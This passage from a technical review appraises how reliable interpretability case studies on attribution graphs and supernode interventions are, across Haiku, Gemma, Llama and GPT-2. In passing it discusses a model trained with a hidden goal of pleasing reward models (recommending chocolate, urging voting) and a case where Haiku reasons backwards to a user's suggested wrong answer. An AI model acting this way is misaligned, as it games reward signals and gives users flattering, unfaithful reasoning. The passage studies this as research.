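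Chocolate is a clearer case of a separate path. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answers "Chocolate". In the graph, the bias features promote this answer only weakly, while features for ordinary cooking, such as those for herbs, promote it more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues think training created a direct habit of recommending chocolate in recipes, in addition to the general tendency to satisfy reward models.

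Negative steering on the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but that doesn't make them the main cause. Suppose "Chocolate" leads by 2 logits, with 4 coming from the cooking features, 1 from the bias features and −3 from everything else. Ablating the bias features reduces the lead to 1. Setting them to M = −2 lowers the original lead by 3, which puts "vegetables" ahead by 1 even though the cooking features contribute four times as much as the bias features. Ablating each path separately at M = 0 and reporting the logits would give a fairer comparison.

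Direct training may not always create a separate path. The researchers had also trained the model to encourage voting in political discussions, and inhibiting the bias features eliminated that behavior in the law school example. Perhaps the trained habit depends on a political context, and a question about law schools didn't trigger it. Repeating the experiment with a political question would test this.

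### Telling the explanations apart

Nobody knows how common each of these causes is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found no standalone audit of how faithful cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs are. For now, researchers have to diagnose each imperfect result separately:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Follow-up measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The target changes as predicted, but the answer survives | Parallel path, missing members or error nodes | Inhibit the other path too; add similar features from the unpruned graph; calculate the share of input from error nodes |
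| The target changes less than predicted | Compensation, or a step that the original model doesn't use | Hold other components at their original values and see whether the effect grows; block the supposed step |
| Nothing changes | Features that only look relevant, influence through attention, or a target below its threshold | Compare downstream connections; repeat with attention free; measure the target's pre-activation |
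| An effect appears only at extreme strength | Small or incomplete group, or a disturbance outside the normal range | Test matched random groups at the same strength; add members; plot the effect from M = 1 downward |
| Nearly every group weakens | Normalization or general damage | Make a random edit of the same size |
| One unexpected group or answer appears | Inactive feature switching on, a member with several meanings, or a change in attention | Record all features after the edit and ablate the new ones; leave out the suspect member; compare frozen and free attention |
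| Two groups affect the output but barely affect each other | Parallel paths, token order, or a link through attention | Ablate both and compare with the sum of the separate effects; check token positions; repeat with attention free |
| Activating one group works, but activating its opponent doesn't | Threshold, or stronger competing input | Measure the pre-activation; inhibit the competing group at the same time |

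## How reliable the published examples are

The best-known supernode experiments come from prompts whose graphs made sense to the researchers. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from that quarter. They call these "success cases" and warn that the limits of their tools biased the sample. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

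Published examples are more reliable if researchers chose the prompts before running the interventions. If they chose a prompt because its graph was readable, the published cases exaggerate how often the method works, but the intervention is still a fair test of that graph. Choosing prompts because the intervention worked also leads them to publish too many lucky results. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. They also reported unexpected results, such as being unable to make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse using the "unknown name" features. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence about the Dallas prompt, but we can't infer much from it about randomly chosen prompts.

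Most of the case studies rely on one prompt or a handful. In the medical example, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features on a single prompt. They published graphs but no interventions for three similar cases, in which the model suggested asking about neck stiffness, a rash and chest pain. In the chest pain case, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one heart condition against another. In the poetry example, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

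Patel and colleagues started from a much less selective sample. They took 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, filtered out ones where the next word was too predictable, and had their pipeline annotate all the graphs for Gemma-2-2B. A language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers are active after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", although the text hasn't mentioned water. Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork of the Flathead River". The result suggests that an appealing example can be far from typical, though two in 1,000 isn't a success rate, because the researchers looked at only ten graphs and were searching for surprises.

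### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original interventions, because Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Haiku or 18L, or the transcoders trained for them. It also hasn't released the model with the hidden goal or that model's transcoder, which had 10 million features.

Outsiders can still inspect the interactive graphs, which list the features in each supernode and their strongest edges. They can use the graphs to question a label or a grouping, or to work out what the graph predicts for an intervention, but they can't tell whether a different layer range, a weaker steering factor or a random group of features would have changed the result.

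Some predictions can be tested by anyone who can send the model prompts, without access to its features. In one case study, a user asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the user's answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always reached the correct answer despite the hint. These results confirm that the model relied on the hint in the cosine problem, but they don't test the division step, because a model that reached the suggested answer in some other way would behave the same.

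The remaining option is to repeat the work on an open model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. A 5-million-feature CLT for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. A successful replication would make the original claim more plausible, but a failure would be harder to interpret because a small model may lack a mechanism that Haiku has.

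### Samples, error bars and controls

Sampling the same prompt many times shows how stable a result is on that prompt, but not whether it holds on others. In the law school example from the hidden-goal model, inhibiting the bias features lowered the share of responses about calling 9-1-1 from 21 in 50 to 3 in 50. The rough 95% confidence intervals are 29–56% and 2–16%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 100 responses continue the same answer to the same question.

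The poem experiment covers both kinds of uncertainty better than the other Haiku case studies. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 lines for each intervention on the original couplet, then injected two planned words into 25 randomly chosen poems. If they tried both words in every poem, the reported 70% success rate means 35 of 50 attempts succeeded. The 95% confidence interval is then about 56–81%, which is slightly too narrow because two attempts on the same poem aren't independent.

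Other case studies cover many prompts, but not with interventions. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but the published inhibition results are for "36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. They also measured how often the same features are active on translations of the same paragraph, and found far more overlap in the middle layers than at either end of the model. These data are good evidence that the features have stable meanings, but they don't show whether inhibiting or swapping groups of them would have the expected effect on all those inputs.

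Controls are more common in later work. Birardi and Paulo compared their swaps with random groups and with the most influential features, Hanna and Ameisen steered random active features, and Mazur and colleagues used blinded annotators. Arora and colleagues gave error bars for the rates of unsafe medical advice in *ADAG*. The Anthropic case studies mostly compare one labelled group with another on the same prompt, or the same features at different token positions. These comparisons can separate two roles, but they don't show how often an arbitrary group of the same size and influence would produce an equally impressive result.

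### How well graphs predict single ablations

The single-feature ablations on 20 prompts tested the graphs more systematically. Ameisen and colleagues first checked whether ablating features with more influence in the graph had a larger effect on the model's output. They measured this effect by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the ablation. A feature's influence predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. So following indirect paths through the graph has some value.

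They then compared the graph's influence scores between features with the measured effects, which gave the average Spearman correlation of 0.72. To measure the effects of a feature in layer i, they clamped the MLP outputs from layer i to layer i + 2 and recorded the absolute change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so 0.72 doesn't mean that the graph was right 72% of the time. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

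Constrained patching guaranteed some of that agreement, because features in layers i + 1 to i + 3 have to match their direct edges in the graph. But the edit omits whatever the ablated feature writes after layer i + 2, which could make a correct graph look less accurate for targets in later layers. The published figure doesn't separate nearby targets from distant ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.72 comes from indirect effects.

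Taking absolute values also hides serious errors in the direction of an effect. If the graph predicts that a feature will fall by 40% and it rises by 40%, the result counts as agreement. Supernode experiments usually test a predicted direction, so they are stricter than the correlation in this respect.

### Why the average doesn't settle group tests

Predictions for supernodes could be more or less accurate than the correlation of 0.72 for single features suggests. Suppose a group has six features, the graph predicts that each will lower a target by 1 unit, and each prediction is typically off by 0.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the group prediction is typically off by about 1.2 units out of 6, or 20%. If the transcoder makes the same mistake for all six, the errors add up to 3 units, or 50%. Near-duplicate features seem likely to share at least some errors.

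This calculation also assumes that the effects of the features simply add up, which may be wrong because the model's MLPs are nonlinear and similar features can substitute for each other. Steering makes the problem worse because it changes the model's activations more. If six equally strong features write in the same direction, setting them all to M = −1 makes a change 12 times as large as ablating one of them. A graph that is accurate for the smaller change may not be accurate at that size.

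The average covers every feature in the graph, most of which contribute little. Researchers build supernodes from features that look important, and the graph may be more accurate for those. A rank correlation can also be high because the graph separates strong effects from negligible ones, even if it doesn't reliably rank an effect of 6 above an effect of 3.

The most direct solution would be to repeat the experiment with supernodes. A researcher could take every supernode in a random sample of graphs, predict the signed change in every other supernode, run each intervention at several strengths, and publish all the errors. Ameisen and colleagues say that they would ideally be able to predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, and that their validation falls well short of this.

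### How the two models drift apart

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. With attention frozen, they made the same change to both models at a single token position and measured how the residual stream changed in later layers. They used three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector, and perturbing an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic.

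One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Both figures are averages, but they are consistent with a prediction that is roughly the right size and points somewhat the wrong way. For example, if the original model changes by 10 units, a predicted change of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has 8 units in the right direction, which is 2 too few, and 6 units at a right angle to it. The squared error is then 2² + 6² = 40, which is 40% of 10².

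The agreement gets much worse over later layers, because each layer of the replacement model responds to an input that is already slightly wrong. The sizes of the changes diverge more than their directions do. Larger transcoders had slightly worse directional agreement than smaller ones, and their errors in size grew faster. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error than cross-layer transcoders at first, but after several layers, errors built up slightly faster with the largest per-layer transcoders.

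The detailed results are for 18L, while most of the famous examples are from Haiku. Haiku's largest CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs less accurately than 18L's, so there is no reason to assume Haiku's replacement model tracks the original model any better than 18L's does.

These results are hard to reconcile with the case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" form a chain across many layers, where the replacement model should be unreliable, yet the interventions mostly had the effects the graph predicted. Several explanations are possible, and they have very different implications.

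The most favorable explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Cosine similarity covers all of the residual stream's many dimensions, while a supernode reads only a few directions in it. The replacement model could be accurate in the directions that "say Austin" reads even if it is wrong in most of the stream. The prompts with readable graphs may also be the ones where the replacement model works best.

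A less favorable explanation is that the case studies are easy tests to pass. Even at a cosine of 0.3, 3 units of a predicted 10-unit change are in the right direction, so a researcher who checks only whether a group goes up or down may count the result as a success. If four groups were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently, all four would match the graph by luck one time in 16. Trying several layer ranges and steering factors raises the chance of a lucky match. This explanation is more plausible for plots of falling activations than for an answer such as "Sacramento", which is very unlikely to appear by luck.

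Testing randomly chosen graphs could help distinguish between the explanations. If supernode tests are accurate because they measure the right directions, the graph should predict effect sizes reasonably well even between groups many layers apart. If the tests are merely easy to pass, accuracy should fall with distance as the cosine similarity does. Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to trust a graph's short steps than the numbers it implies for a long chain.

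### Two-step questions in Gemma-2-2B

Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations jointly reviewed their replications in 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features when completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph has shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" too, as in Haiku. They describe the picture as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces, and note that small models tend to have less interesting behaviors to study.

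Reproducing the two-step graph alone is only a partial replication, but several groups have also repeated the joint intervention in the same model. Hanna and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" group to demonstrate their library, Lin did the same on Neuronpedia, and Birardi and Paulo ran thousands of swaps with controls. Patel and colleagues also tested prompts other than the Dallas one. Their pipeline found an intermediate group for 97 of 100 questions about capitals, and they steered that group on each of the 97.

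These replications aren't all independent of the original team. Lindsey and Ameisen helped to write both the library and the 2025 review. Most of the replications use the same library and public transcoders, so a flaw in those transcoders could affect all of those replications. Patel and colleagues also found that, on arithmetic questions, their method's labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

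### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

The most useful replication doesn't use transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues traced the question about Dallas through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their graph contained 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" and "Texas" groups have only two neurons each.

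The features in each group were then steered together in the original model, and the rest of the model was left free to respond. Steering five of the six groups changed the top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, "state", didn't change the top answer.

This method uses no transcoder, so its success can't be a side effect of one. A transcoder could in principle introduce a "Texas" step that the original model doesn't use, but that wouldn't make the step appear in the neurons of a different model. The result therefore supports the two-step account much more than another experiment with the same transcoders would.

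The replication has some weaknesses. Arora and colleagues knew which categories they were looking for when they picked 23 of 257 neurons, so they didn't discover the six groups blind. They also selected one steering factor between −4 and 4 for each group, and they steered whole groups only on the Texas question.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron from "say a capital" on the wider set of 50 questions. Turning it down changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That is good evidence for a separate step from state to capital, but it doesn't test a supernode. Their follow-up, *ADAG*, adds group ablations on questions with other answers. They also repeated the analyses in that paper on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba.

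### Images of Mars and Earth

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images and text. They trained per-layer transcoders on a mixture of text and images, traced graphs, and had human experts group features with similar functions.

The paper's clearest experiment uses the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. It suppresses a group of visual Mars features in the middle layers and activates the Earth features found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the final answer change to Earth-related concepts. This is the same kind of joint swap as replacing "Texas" with "California".

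Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the results qualitatively. The experiment therefore shows that the grouped features work as expected in the replacement model, but not that the original Gemma-3-4B would respond in the same way, which is the main thing a supernode test should establish. Repeating the experiment with the original MLPs would be a simple and valuable improvement.

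Yang and colleagues base some of their other explanations on graphs. When shown a hand with six fingers, the model outputs "5". In the graph, visual features for a hand connect to features for the number five, and they found no feature for six. They suggest that the model relies on what hands usually look like instead of counting. If so, inhibiting the hand features should weaken "5", but it might not produce "6" if the model never represented the sixth finger.

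### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Replications usually compare a new graph with an old one, and both could be wrong in the same way. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task that researchers had already studied by other means. GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

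Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then examined the most influential features on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and others respond to whether a number is odd or even.

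The cross-layer transcoder found features that are relevant to the task, but they split the computation differently from the neurons. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this is probably because transcoders are trained to be sparse, which favors features that each respond to a narrow set of inputs. Many narrow features could together produce a correct comparison even if none of them does so alone.

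Grouping the features into a supernode would be a natural way to test that idea, but Goodfire didn't do this. The study therefore repeats the graph and the analysis of individual features, but not the joint intervention. A follow-up could group the features that favor later years and inhibit them together for every starting year. If the group performs the comparison, the model should give years that are too early across the whole range, not just around 1711.

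### Related evidence for other examples

Research outside the supernode literature supports some of the claims. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models add numbers using a collection of parallel heuristics, which broadly agrees with the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. The graph for 18L has the same general structure, although its features are less precise than Haiku's. The individual features fit less well with other researchers' evidence for a helix-like representation of numbers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the parallel paths than for the exact list of features along them.

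The familiar-name example also has independent support. Lindsey and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. That work supports the claim that such features exist and affect the model, but not the particular circuit in Haiku, in which "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" features.

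For the antonym example, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a graph of the French prompt in Gemma-2-2B, but no swap of the operation, the operand or the language. In the same review, they describe an experiment by Hanna and Mueller on how Llama 3.2 1B continues ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing features that mark the ends of clauses altered how the model continued the sentence. This suggests that feature interventions are useful beyond the original examples, although it doesn't confirm any of them.

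### Comparing the examples

The ratings below are judgments of how reliable each example is. They give the most weight to specific changes in the original model's output and to joint interventions that other researchers have repeated. Large falls in activation count for less because the method guarantees some of them. The repetition column covers only the studies discussed so far, so an example with no repetition listed may have been repeated elsewhere.

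| Example | Prompts with interventions | Main evidence | Repetition by others | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | 1 in Haiku; at least 97 in Gemma-2-2B | Selective effects and a swap to a chosen capital | Joint interventions in Gemma-2-2B and, with neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B | High for the two-step path, which coexists with shortcuts |
| Planned rhymes | 1 couplet and 25 random poems in Haiku | Injected words, repeated samples and a control for token position | Mixed results in open models, with different methods | High that Haiku can plan; low that models generally plan in the same way |
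| Antonyms in three languages | 3 versions of one prompt | Three swaps that each changed one part of the answer | Graph only | Moderate; the synonym swap needed unnatural strength |
| Familiar and unfamiliar names | A handful of names | Invented answers and refusals, with one unexpected failure | Related features found with another method | Moderate for the features; lower for the full circuit |
| Addition | 36 + 59 and one citation | Selective effects and a predicted final digit | Parallel heuristics found with other methods | Moderate for separate paths; low for the exact features |
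| Hidden goal | 3 prompts in one specially trained model | Large drops in unusual behaviors | None | Moderate for that model |
| "DAG" acronym | 1 in 18L | Replacement acronyms that mostly fit the graph | Similar letter features in other models, but no joint test | Moderate for the role of "Group"; lower for the rest |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 1 in 18L | Two groups that affect the answer but barely affect each other | None for the two paths | Low to moderate |
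| Preeclampsia | 1 in Haiku | A plausible replacement symptom | None | Low to moderate |
| Mars and Earth | 1 pair of images in Gemma-3-4B | A swap in the replacement model | None | Low for the original model |
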